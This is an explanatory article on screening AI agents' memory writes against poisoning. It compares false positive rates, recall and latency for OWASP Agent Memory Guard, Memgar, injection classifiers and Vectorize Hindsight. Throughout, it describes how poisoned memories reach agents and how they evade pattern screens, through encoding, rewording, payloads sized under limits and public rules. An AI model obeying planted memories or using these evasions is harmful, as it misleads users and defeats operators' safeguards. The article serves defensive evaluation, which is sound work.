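# False positives, latency and bypass when agent memory is screened before storage

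## What a memory write is and what screening can get wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. The model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so many developers give the agent a memory. This consists of a store outside the model that holds short texts, facts or records, and software that later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. A memory write happens when the agent saves something to that store.

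Much of what an agent writes to memory comes from sources the user does not control, such as web pages and incoming email, and a false entry can mislead the agent for as long as it stays in the store. Some developers therefore use write screening, which checks each candidate memory before storing it. Screening sometimes rejects good memories, still misses some false ones, and delays every write. If a language model does the checking, screening also adds the cost of running the model.

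### From a conversation to the store and back

Suppose an employee, while asking an office assistant for help with an expenses form, mentions that the company now books its trips through an agency called Harbour Travel. The assistant usually does not keep the whole conversation. Instead, a language model reads the exchange and extracts what looks worth keeping, in this case a sentence naming the company's travel agency. This sentence is called the candidate memory. If the system has a screen, the candidate must pass it before entering the store. Three weeks later, the employee asks for a train to Leeds. The software searches the store for related entries and adds this one to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The assistant then goes directly to Harbour Travel.

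The same fact could also arrive from a web page. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant's browser tool fetches a page containing text that human visitors cannot see. The assistant stores that text as a useful fact about booking, and when someone later asks for travel advice, it recommends a fake provider. The candidate memory in such a case could match the employee's word for word and differ only in provenance, the record of where a memory came from. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), current agent systems have no robust way of tracking provenance.

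Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something, and it stores what the instruction specifies.
- A standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction happens when a conversation outgrows the context window or ends: the model summarizes it and the summary goes into memory.
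- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

They rate procedures as the higher-impact target because a stored procedure directs what the agent does next time, while a stored fact only informs it. They also found that agent systems typically have no validation step between deciding to write a memory and storing it.

Agent memory can be checked at several points. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, guidance for customers of Amazon's agent memory service, recommends one check before the raw event enters short-term storage and another before consolidation, the later step that merges events into long-term records. It also warns against checking only what users type, since tool outputs, messages from other agents and consolidation all write to memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how classifiers in Microsoft 365 Copilot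 look for malicious input and remove it before storage, while a separate check compares each explicit memory write with what the user intended. The last possible point is retrieval, where a check is called a read-time filter. Microsoft recommends re-evaluating stored memories before use because an entry that was safe to store can later go stale or be tampered with.

Where the check runs matters because the text changes before it is stored. A check on the raw page covers the original wording, including any phrase aimed at the model rather than a human reader, but it must also process a lot of irrelevant text. After extraction, there is only one short sentence to check, and the model may have paraphrased away whatever was suspicious. Compaction makes this worse. The summarizing prompts that Dash and colleagues examined typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources,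 so a planted claim and a user's own statement can come out in the same neutral prose.

A screen that flags a write can block it, redact it (store it with parts removed, as Copilot's classifiers do) or quarantine it (set it aside for review). AWS recommends blocking clearly harmful writes and queuing ambiguous ones for human review, along with the agent, session, time and source of each.

### Why planted content outlasts its session

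Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects later behavior. It is related to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads divert it from its task. An injected instruction works only while it is in the model's context, so it normally stops working when the session ends. Poisoning needs only one successful write, after which the agent's own retrieval software supplies the content to the model, which treats it as existing knowledge.

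The attacker's page or email can disappear before the planted memory takes effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls this delayed attack sleeper memory poisoning, and its experiments planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a false memory and then records what it did can store the falsehood again. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, tracks persistence, where the original entry remains and is still retrieved, separately from propagation, where later writes copy the poison into new entries or previously clean ones.

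The delay also makes testing harder. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, reports on 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks, some of which looked like normal behavior until late in the interaction. Attacks that drifted slowly or waited for a trigger could get past evaluations that examined one step at a time. A write screen that judges each candidate memory on its own can miss such attacks for the same reason.

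Security bodies now treat memory poisoning as a standard category of risk. OWASP (2025), a community organization known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, drawing on more than 100 contributors. Entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", is broader than memory poisoning alone. According to *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), it covers an agent's long-term memory, its current context window and the document collections it searches. Sotiropoulos tells developers to validate content before storing it. MITRE's *Memory* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is narrower and covers only manipulation of a model's memory that carries over into future chat sessions.

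Memory poisoning has remedies other than screening. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that he and his colleagues at Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Content from one software project could enter persistent memory and keep affecting the agent's behavior in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic fixed this by taking user memories out of the system prompt, which lowered their authority without checking their content.

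### How often it happens outside research

The best field evidence as of late 2026 concerns advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts intended to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, each promoting itself. Typically, a button offering to summarize a page with AI opened the user's assistant with the company's text already filled in. This is difficult for any screen that relies on provenance, because the text arrives through the user's own input.

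These were attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It counted distinct prompts and gave no figure for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything.

Outside advertising, most recorded cases are demonstrations. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported in November that, according to practitioners, attackers do not yet use the technique widely and most known examples come from researchers. Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two agent systems, but this is the share of deliberate attempts that worked and does not measure how often ordinary agents are attacked. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that published success rates came from idealized conditions, although researchers have shown the attack against assistants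 already on the market.

None of this gives the share of ordinary memory writes that are poisoned, which is the number that matters most for judging a screen. That share is probably very small for most agents, but it could be much larger for an agent that mostly reads strangers' web pages than for one that only talks to its owner.

### Four outcomes, three measures

A write is either poisoned or legitimate, and the screen either stops it or lets it through. "Stops" here covers blocking, redacting and quarantining.

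| | Screen stops the write | Screen lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned write | Caught (true positive, TP) | Bypass (false negative, FN) |
| Legitimate write | False positive (FP) | Stored as it should be (true negative, TN) |

Three ratios summarize the table:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

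The false positive rate is the share of legitimate writes that the screen stops. Recall is the share of poisoned writes that it catches, so the bypass rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of stopped writes that really were poisoned. (Some screens look for forbidden content, such as passwords, instead of poison, and the same ratios apply.)

A developer can always raise recall by accepting more false positives. A screen that stopped everything would have a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, and loosening a rule to match more variants of an attack moves the screen in that direction. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a recall figure quoted without a false positive rate.

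### What happens when poisoned writes are rare

Suppose a screen with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate checks 10,000 writes, 10 of them poisoned. It stops 9 of the poisoned writes and misses one. It also stops about 50 of the 9,990 legitimate writes. Its precision is therefore about 15%, because only 9 of the roughly 59 writes it stops are poisoned.

If poisoning is ten times rarer, with one poisoned write in 10,000, the same screen catches an average of 0.9 poisoned writes per 10,000 writes and still stops about 50 legitimate ones. Its precision falls to about 1.8%.

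| Poisoned share of 10,000 writes | Poisoned writes caught | Legitimate writes stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 25 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |

This screen would have a precision above 99% on a benchmark in which half the writes are attacks, but that figure is almost useless for estimating its precision in use.

Better recall would raise precision only slightly. If the screen caught all 10 poisoned writes in the first example, precision would rise from 15% to 17%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 26%. For half of the stopped writes to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one legitimate write in 1,100. Rates that low are hard to measure. A screen with a true false positive rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of passing a test of 100 legitimate writes with no false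 positives. A tester needs about 600 legitimate writes with no false positives to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, the automatic monitoring of computer systems for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 then belong to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all of these records, only two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate does. He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon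 learn to ignore every alarm.

That last worry also applies to quarantine. In the first example, a reviewer reads between six and seven quarantined memories for each poisoned one, and in the second, about 57. Blocking is different because the user loses the memory, whereas an intrusion alarm takes an analyst some minutes while the traffic continues.

A screen with low precision can still be worth using. In the first example, it rejects 50 good memories to keep out 9 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a poisoned memory does more than about six times the harm of a lost one. That seems likely for an agent that can make payments. If poisoning is ten times rarer, a poisoned memory has to do about 56 times the harm, and it is much less clear that the screen is worthwhile, particularly for an assistant that mostly remembers how people like their emails written.

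The calculation also assumes that every legitimate memory is equally likely to be blocked, which is surely too optimistic. A Microsoft article gives a user's rule that the assistant should always respond formally as an example of a useful stored memory, but it also lists "always" among the words to watch for in prompts copied from elsewhere. Standing instructions from users look much like those from attackers. If false positives are concentrated among these instructions, a disproportionate share of the 50 lost memories would be ones that users deliberately asked the agent to keep.

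### Why nobody notices a wrongly blocked memory

In the Harbour Travel example, if the screen blocks the write, the conversation about the expenses form carries on as before. Three weeks later the employee asks for a train to Leeds, the memory search finds nothing about travel agencies, and the assistant suggests a general booking site. No error appears, because an empty search result is normal. The employee may conclude that the assistant forgot the fact or never picked it up. Both are plausible, since extraction discards most of what people say.

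Timing makes a wrongly refused write even harder to notice. Memory events usually happen asynchronously from the user's interaction, as Microsoft points out, so the refusal often comes when the user is no longer watching. A user who later opens the list of saved memories can spot and delete a strange entry, but would notice a missing one only if they remembered the information they had relied on the agent to keep.

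Logs help reveal false positives only if they are designed to record rejected writes. Copilot writes an audit record when a memory is updated, but a refused write updates nothing, so a log of changes alone would not include it. AWS recommends recording every outcome (pass, block or quarantine) and raising an alarm when rejections climb. That alarm would detect a sudden wave of attacks or a badly written new rule, but it would miss a steady 50 rejections per 10,000 writes, and the count alone cannot separate good memories from bad ones. A bypass at least leaves an entry in the store for an investigator to find. To learn how many legitimate memories a screen is rejecting, someone has to read the rejected writes, or run the screen on writes already known to be legitimate and count how many it blocks.

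## Pattern rules in OWASP Agent Memory Guard

OWASP Agent Memory Guard is open-source software that a developer places between an agent and its memory store. OWASP publishes it as the reference implementation for ASI06, the memory entry in its Top 10, so other developers will probably copy parts of it. It is a pattern filter, which compares text with fixed rules and never calls a language model. Many such rules are regular expressions, which describe a class of strings, such as a certain prefix followed by exactly 20 digits. These rules run fast, and when one makes a mistake, a person can usually work out why. The project's creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, has done so for the attacks that the Guard missed in its published benchmark.

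### How the Guard checks a write

The Guard treats memory as a set of named entries. Each entry has a key, which works like a file path (`session.notes`, for example), and a value, which is the text under that key. When an agent writes to memory, the Guard runs the key and the new value through a series of detectors before the store receives anything. Reads go through the same pipeline. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* lists five kinds of check:

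- The injection detector searches the text for phrases that are typical of prompt injection.
- The sensitive-data detector searches for personal data and for secrets such as access tokens, the strings that let a program log in to a service.
- The protected-key check disregards the text and looks only at the key. It fires when a write would change an entry that the developer has reserved, such as the user's role.
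- The size check fires when a value is unusually large or has suddenly grown.
- The integrity check covers entries that should never change, such as the user's ID. It uses SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and fires when an entry no longer matches its saved fingerprint.

The integrity check mainly catches tampering that bypasses the agent, such as direct edits to the database, so it adds little to the screening of ordinary writes. OWASP also lists a detector for entries that change suspiciously often.

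A detector only produces a finding. The developer writes a policy file that pairs each kind of finding with one of four actions: allow, redact, quarantine or block. OWASP's sample policy blocks injection phrases and changes to protected keys, redacts secrets, quarantines oversized values and allows everything else. In OWASP's examples, the Guard allows a note about discussing the third-quarter roadmap, redacts an access token and blocks an injected instruction that would have replaced the agent's goal.

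The damage from a false positive depends on the action assigned to the rule. If the secrets rule fires by mistake, the user loses only one string, but a mistaken match on the injection rule loses the whole memory. A developer can change one word in the policy to quarantine those writes instead, though someone then has to review them. A blocked write raises an error in the calling program, and the Guard records every decision, so a developer can find out about refusals or pass them on to the user. If a poisoned memory gets through, an operator can roll the store back to an earlier snapshot.

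Because the Guard allows everything else by default, it can store harmful content that looks ordinary. A recommendation for a fake travel agency, as in Forcepoint's demonstration, matches none of the checks because it is short, contains no injection phrase or secret, and is stored under an ordinary key. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* similarly criticizes the Guard for having no detector that uses a language model to read prose. Vectorize sells the competing product, which also begins with pattern stages, but the criticism follows from the Guard's design.

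### How much 55 test cases can establish

The benchmark has 15 benign samples and 40 attack payloads that the project selected by hand. The Guard caught 37 of the attacks and flagged none of the benign samples, which gives 92.5% recall and 100% precision, as Help Net Security reports. The samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate for false positives. If the Guard wrongly stops a share $p$ of all legitimate writes, the chance that it stops none of 15 is $(1-p)^{15}$. An exact 95% interval leaves out values of $p$ that would make this result less than 2.5% likely, so its upper limit is

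$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.218$$

A false positive rate of almost 22% is thus compatible with a perfect score on these 15 samples. The same method gives the other intervals below. (The counts for secrets and size follow from the published percentages and the number of misses in each category.)

| Measure | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0% to 21.8% |
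| Recall, all attacks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 79.6% to 98.4% |
| Recall, secrets and personal data | 10 of 12 (83%) | 51.6% to 97.9% |
| Recall, size | 4 of 5 (80%) | 28.4% to 99.5% |

A false positive rate as high as 22% seems unlikely for rules this narrow, but the benchmark can't rule out lower rates that would still be a serious problem. A screen that wrongly blocked one in 20 legitimate writes would have a 46% chance of letting all 15 samples through.

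The precision figure is even less informative, because 73% of the test cases were attacks. If one write in 1,000 were poisoned, the Guard's precision could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 100%, depending on where its false positive rate falls in that interval.

These intervals are also valid only if the test cases are a fair sample of the inputs the Guard would receive in use, which they almost certainly aren't. The attacks fall into four categories (injection, protected keys, sensitive data and size), and each category matches one of the Guard's detectors. None of them covers a plain false statement like the one about the travel agency. So 92.5% is an estimate of recall on the kinds of attack the Guard's developers designed it to catch.

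Figures from Memgar, another open-source memory screen, illustrate how much detection rates can depend on the choice of attacks. Memgar combines 782 patterns with other checks, including one that compares texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). By its maker's count, it caught 94.6% of 74 memory-poisoning attacks but only 57.4% of 500 attacks from public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Memgar's maker points out that jailbreaks are a different threat, so part of the drop is expected. Still, the higher figure alone would give a buyer a poor idea of how Memgar performs on attacks chosen by someone else.

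The latency result is much easier to accept. The Guard's median was 59 microseconds per test, so 10,000 writes at that rate would take about 0.6 seconds. Memgar's median is 9 milliseconds for short, harmless user input and between 39 and 100 milliseconds for new text from outside, when it has to compute an embedding. The two projects measured on different machines, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest writes take. But even if the Guard were 100 times slower than its benchmark suggests, no user would notice the delay, and it has no model to pay for, so for a screen like this, mistakes matter far more than speed or price.

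### Why the rules missed three attacks

Two of the three missed payloads were access tokens that were too long to match the Guard's patterns, which specify a prefix and an exact number of characters after it. The test token in GitHub's format was one character too long, and the one in Google's format was three characters too long.

According to Help Net Security, the developers chose fixed lengths deliberately. A pattern that accepts any length catches more tokens but also matches more random strings of letters and digits, such as file hashes and order numbers. However, a fixed-length pattern stops catching a provider's new tokens as soon as the provider lengthens them, and nothing alerts the operator that secrets are getting through.

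How worthwhile it is to require an exact length depends on the secret. Google's tokens begin with four fixed characters. In random text drawn from 64 possible characters, the chance of those four appearing at a given position is about 1 in 17 million, so a pattern with a looser length requirement would rarely match by accident in memories a sentence or two long. The exact length probably adds very little precision here. It matters more for secrets without a distinctive prefix, because there is little else for the pattern to match.

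It is also unclear how serious these two misses are. The developers checked their patterns against the providers' documentation, so the missed tokens were longer than the documented formats. If GitHub and Google have started to issue tokens of these lengths, the patterns are out of date. If whoever wrote the test cases typed a few characters too many, the Guard missed two strings that were not valid tokens, and the benchmark slightly understates the Guard's recall. Either way, Gudur plans to add patterns with higher recall in version 0.3.0.

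The third miss was a 58,913-byte block of structured data, about 10% below the size limit of 64 kilobytes. A lower limit would still miss payloads just under it, and would catch more legitimate documents. The Guard has a second size check, which fires when a value is ten times larger than the previous value under the same key. Help Net Security reports that this check would have caught the payload in production, but the benchmark starts every test with an empty memory, so there was no previous value to compare. This is a reasonable defense of the Guard, but it holds only for keys that already have a much smaller value, since the first write to a new key has no previous value in production either.

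A size limit can be much tighter if the developer knows what a normal memory looks like. According to *Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's documentation for the open-source agent Hermes, the agent's entire main memory file can hold at most 2,200 characters, roughly a thirtieth of what the Guard accepts in one entry. If a write would exceed this limit, the agent receives an error along with the current entries, shortens or removes some of them, and tries again. The agent can therefore still save a legitimate memory that was too long at first, whereas a quarantined memory can be restored only if someone reviews it.

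### What an attacker gains from reading the rules

Anyone can download the Guard's code, and an attacker may also be able to see the policy file. This exposure weakens some checks far more than others.

An attacker who knows the rules still can't get past the protected-key check by rewording the text, because the check depends on where the write is going. The integrity check is equally safe, because knowing that the Guard uses SHA-256 gives an attacker no practical way to alter an entry while keeping its fingerprint. Text matching is weaker, because someone who has read a pattern can look for a form it doesn't cover. Help Net Security gives the example of secrets that an attacker has encoded or slightly altered, which can get past a detector unless it first converts the text to a standard form. Injection phrases are probably even more exposed, since there are many more ways to phrase an instruction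 than to write a token.

The robust checks cover only entries that a developer has listed in advance. A useful memory must also accept new notes and facts, and for those the Guard relies on matching text. Gudur calls the current detectors "a first layer" and expects teams that face more serious threats to add others. Version 0.3.0 is supposed to let teams add their own detectors and keep them out of the public policy. That would make attacks harder to prepare in advance, although an attacker who can see which writes succeed could still learn something by trial and error.

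A screen can also have its own security flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10223* (2026) records a medium-severity injection weakness in the function Hermes Agent uses to scan new memories, which was fixed in version 0.15.0.

The obvious way to find out how much secrecy matters is to test the Guard with attacks written by someone who has read its rules. Gudur has announced such a test set as an addition to AgentThreatBench, a benchmark in Inspect Evals, which is an open collection of AI tests. The documentation in Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* covers 24 samples, ten of them about memory, and mentions no set of this kind. The memory samples also begin after the write has happened. They give an agent a store that already contains adversarial entries and check whether it still answers correctly, so they test the agent and leave the Guard out. (Vectorize attributes the Guard's 92.5% to AgentThreatBench.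 This looks like a mix-up, since 55 test cases can't come from a benchmark of 24.)

It is unclear how much the software has changed since the benchmark. OWASP's roadmap scheduled version 0.3.0 for the second quarter of 2026 and version 0.4.0, with machine-learning detection, for the third. The launch text in Product Hunt's *Agent Memory Guard* already claims machine-learning detection and seven layers of checks, but gives no version number or accuracy results. It also repeats the median latency of 59 microseconds. If that number is still correct, the learned detector is either extremely small or doesn't run on every write. More likely, the number comes from the rule-based version. As of early October 2026, OWASP does not appear to have published accuracy figures for a version with machine learning, or any results on the evasion-aware set.

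### Harmless text that sets off a rule

A company's security team might ask its assistant to remember the wording of a scam email so it can warn employees who receive it. The memory is legitimate, but it contains the phrases that an injection detector searches for. A regular expression cannot distinguish a sentence that gives an instruction from one that reports it.

Security teams are the clearest example of users affected by false positives, but not the only one. Nous Research's examples of good memories for Hermes include a reminder that the user changes API keys every month and a note on where to find the SSH key (a login credential) for a test server. Hermes also blocks memories that match patterns for credential theft and SSH backdoors, so its rules have to distinguish a note about a key from an attempt to steal one. A rule that only looked for terms such as "API key" and "SSH key"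 would reject both recommended memories. Memgar's documentation lists security research, policy documents and administrators' instructions as possible causes of false positives. On its own set of memory writes, Memgar wrongly blocked 3 of 50 benign ones (6%, exact 95% confidence interval 1.3% to 16.5%).

The best-known measurement of the problem uses NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences that Li and Liu (2024) built in *InjecGuard*. To find trigger words, they compared how often words occur in prompt injections and in ordinary requests, then had a language model and three people with security expertise prune the list. A language model wrote sentences around the remaining 113 words, using one to three in each, and people checked that the sentences were harmless.

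Li and Liu ran these sentences through several filters. Most were classifiers, small models that learn from examples to label a text as an attack or harmless. A classifier can learn something very similar to a list of forbidden words without being given one. Li and Liu examined the inner workings of a classifier from the company Protect AI and found that it based its label for a programmer's question about ignoring a warning almost entirely on the word "ignore".

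| Filter (2024) | Trigger-word sentences wrongly flagged | Other harmless text wrongly flagged | Attacks caught | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI's classifier | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| GPT-4o, prompted to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
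| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

PromptGuard flagged 99.1% of harmless text containing trigger words, but this is weak evidence about the effect of those words because it also flagged 73% of the other harmless text. The effect is clearer in Protect AI's classifier, whose false positive rate was tolerable on ordinary text but roughly tripled when trigger words appeared. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged harmless text containing trigger words, but it also missed more than 70% of the attacks.

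Li and Liu added attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to the training data for their own filter, InjecGuard. It then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but its false positives on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. They next fed the trained model every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labeled as attacks. After they retrained it with 1,000 harmless sentences containing those fragments, false positives fell to 12.7% and it caught 77.4% of attacks. A filter can therefore sometimes reduce false positives without catching fewer attacks. The gain may be smaller on other text, since the same language model wrote the extra training sentences and the test sentences in much the same way.

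A September 2026 retest, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), found lower false positive rates. It reports rates separately for sentences with one, two and three trigger words, and the highest was 10.62%, or 12 of 113 sentences. These results are not evidence of progress since 2024, because the retest used general safety guards, which look for harmful requests rather than injections and are therefore less likely to react to these words. Llama Guard 3, a guard of this type, already had a rate of 0.3% in the older test.

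Neither study tested memory writes, and every sentence in NotInject contains a trigger word, so these rates are far higher than the same filters would produce on most agents' memories. If 1% of an agent's legitimate writes contain trigger words and the screen flags 43% of those, they add about 0.4 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. If 30% contain them, as might be the case for a security team's assistant, they add 13 points. In one experiment with everyday chats, a set of regular expressions never matched anything.

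A developer can't retrain a regular expression, so the usual remedy is to narrow the rules. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* (2026) describes an extreme version. NVIDIA's NemoClaw checks writes to an agent's memory files for only 14 patterns, all for secrets with an easily recognizable format. When it blocks a write, it returns an error listing the patterns it found, so the agent can remove the secret and save the rest. NVIDIA gives no error rates, but a note about a scam email and a planted recommendation for a fake travel agency would both almost certainly pass.

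## Staged screening in Hindsight Memory Defense

Hindsight is a memory system from Vectorize, and Memory Defense is its write screen. Like OWASP's Guard, Memory Defense matches text against patterns, but it can also send each write to a language model. Vectorize publishes a latency for every stage, so Hindsight is useful for working out how much time a model adds to a write. As of early October 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures, and Vectorize does not appear to have published recall or a false positive rate for any stage.

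According to Vectorize's *Redaction*, the screen checks the original text before a language model extracts the facts that Hindsight stores. A harmless string can therefore set off a rule even if extraction would have discarded it.

The free, open-source version of Hindsight has only one stage, a set of 44 patterns. The other stages come with the paid version, Cloud Enterprise.

### Seven stages in a fixed order

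A developer using the paid version can choose which stages to run on each memory bank (a separate store with its own settings) and what each stage does when it finds something, but cannot change the order of the stages. The first six stages below come from Vectorize's *Memory Defense Overview*, the last from its *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, the actions from its *Building Policies*, and the times from its *FAQ*.

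| Stage | What it looks for | Possible actions | Claimed time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | Secrets in base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters | Allow, redact, block | Under 100 ms |
| 2. Provider secrets | Tokens in 220 known formats | Allow, redact, block | Under 50 ms |
| 3. LLM screen | Passwords and other credentials in ordinary sentences | Allow, redact, block | 500 ms to 2 s for new text, under 10 ms for a cached decision |
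| 4. General patterns | 44 common formats for credentials and personal data | Allow, redact, block | Under 50 ms |
| 5. Injection patterns | Attempts to override the agent's instructions, and known jailbreaks | Allow, block | Under 50 ms |
| 6. Size check | Items above a limit, by default 200 KB | Allow, block | Under 50 ms |
| 7. Protected tags | Resubmitted documents that change or drop a locked label | Block | Under 50 ms |

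Decoding comes first because a pattern cannot match an encoded token. Base64 often appears in ordinary tool output, such as the header a program sends with a user name and password, so this stage catches accidental leaks as well as attempts to hide a secret. It should also catch some of the encoded secrets that can get past OWASP's Guard.

Most of the 220 provider formats come from two open-source secret scanners, GitLeaks and detect-secrets. Vectorize left out the detect-secrets rules that flag random-looking strings, because they matched too many harmless short strings. A secret with no recognizable format therefore passes the second stage, and usually only the LLM screen can catch it. The 44 general patterns are a subset of the 220, so the fourth stage probably adds little when the second is on.

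Vectorize's claim that the LLM screen directly addresses poisoning attacks disguised as plausible prose seems wrong, because the screen only has the model list the credentials in a text. A recommendation for a fake travel agency contains no credentials, so even a perfect screen would let it through. Hindsight's only check for planted instructions is the fifth stage, which matches patterns and so has the same difficulty as the Guard with a note about a scam email. Vectorize itself warns that both stages can fail against a sophisticated attacker.

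The order of the stages also looks wasteful. If a developer turns on every stage, a model processes a 300 KB item (roughly 75,000 tokens of English) before the size check rejects it. The size check doesn't seem to depend on any earlier stage, so running it first would avoid that processing.

Vectorize dropped quarantine from the released version, so the screen must either discard or store a write that merely looks like an injection. Vectorize's pages give conflicting accounts of blocking in the free version. According to the FAQ, the free version turns every block into a redaction, but *Memory Defense* describes a block action that drops the whole item. It adds that screening is off until the developer sets a policy. Developers should test how blocking behaves before relying on it.

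### Time added to each write

Vectorize says the six stages that do not use a model take "well under 200ms" in total, but their ceilings sum to 350 ms (100 ms for decoding and 50 ms for each of the other five). The lower figure may well be right, because the ceilings are probably generous. A size check only compares two numbers, and the Guard's median time in its own benchmark was 59 microseconds. However, a developer who needs a guaranteed limit can only count on 350 ms.

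Vectorize's *Performance* page gives 500 ms to 2 s per batch for a Hindsight write without screening, mostly for the language model that extracts the facts. Even if the pattern stages took the full 200 ms, they would add 10% to 40% to that. The LLM screen takes another 500 ms to 2 s on new text. It cannot run at the same time as extraction, because extraction needs the redacted text, so it roughly doubles the time to write a single new item, to around 1 to 4 s.

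The delay could be worse for larger batches, because extraction time is per batch and LLM screening time is per item. A batch of ten new items waits 5 to 20 s if Hindsight screens them one after another, but little longer than the slowest item takes if it screens them in parallel.

Vectorize does not recommend the LLM screen for most customers and calls it "overkill" for most memory banks. Of its three starter policies, only the one for regulated industries includes this stage. The policy for customer-facing agents uses the other six stages. Most paying customers who follow this advice will therefore run a pattern filter with the same kinds of weakness as the Guard.

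### What the cache saves

Hindsight stores the LLM screen's decision about each text and reuses it if the same text comes back. If a share $h$ of writes finds a stored decision, the average delay is

$$h \, t_{\text{cached}} + (1 - h) \, t_{\text{new}}$$

where $t_{\text{cached}}$ is at most 10 ms and $t_{\text{new}}$ is between 500 ms and 2 s. With 20% hits, this gives about 0.4 s at the fast end (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 1.6 s at the slow end (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 2).

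| Share of writes with a cached decision | Average delay from the LLM screen |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 to 2 s |
| 20% | 0.40 to 1.60 s |
| 50% | 0.26 to 1.01 s |
| 90% | 0.06 to 0.21 s |

Between 61% and 90% of writes would have to hit the cache to bring the average latency down to 200 ms, depending on the model's speed. The average also doesn't describe individual writes well, because a hit takes almost no time and a miss takes the full 0.5 to 2 s. With 20% hits, four writes in five are as slow as they would be with no cache.

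New conversation will rarely hit the cache, because Hindsight stores each decision under a hash, or fingerprint, of the text, and changing one character changes the hash completely. Two employees who tell an assistant about Harbour Travel will almost never use the same words, and even if they do, the surrounding conversation will usually differ. An application that resubmits a whole conversation after every turn also submits a new text each time. If Hindsight hashes smaller chunks, the unchanged beginning might hit the cache, but the latest turn, which the model has never checked, would still miss.

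The hits come mostly from repeated work. Vectorize's examples are reloaded documents, replayed conversations and retried requests. Repeats may be very common in a system that reloads its document collection every night. For an assistant that mostly stores what people have just said to it, even 20% is probably optimistic.

The cache also preserves the model's mistakes for as long as the stored decision lasts. If the model wrongly flags part of a document, resubmitting the document won't clear the flag, and a password the model missed will get through every time someone reloads the page containing it.

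Each miss adds expense as well as delay. Vectorize charges no fee per detection, but the LLM screen draws on the customer's existing budget for model use. At a 20% hit rate, 10,000 writes need 8,000 extra model calls, because Hindsight sends every new item to the model, not only the doubtful ones. For comparison, a sample response in Vectorize's *Retain* shows a one-item write using 2,684 input tokens and 511 output tokens. A screening call that finds nothing produces very little output, so it probably costs less than extraction, but the fixed instructions to the model could still account for most of the price of screening a one-sentence memory.

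### Writing in the background

By default, an application waits for each write to Hindsight to finish. If an agent saves a memory before it replies, the user waits too, and a delay of up to 4 s would be annoying in a chat. Vectorize expects most customers to write in the background or at quiet times, when screening delays matter much less.

According to Vectorize's *Operations*, Hindsight queues a background write, marks it as pending and immediately returns an ID that the application can use to check the write's status. A separate worker process later runs the same extraction and indexing as for a foreground write, then marks the write as completed or failed. The agent cannot retrieve the memory until the worker has finished.

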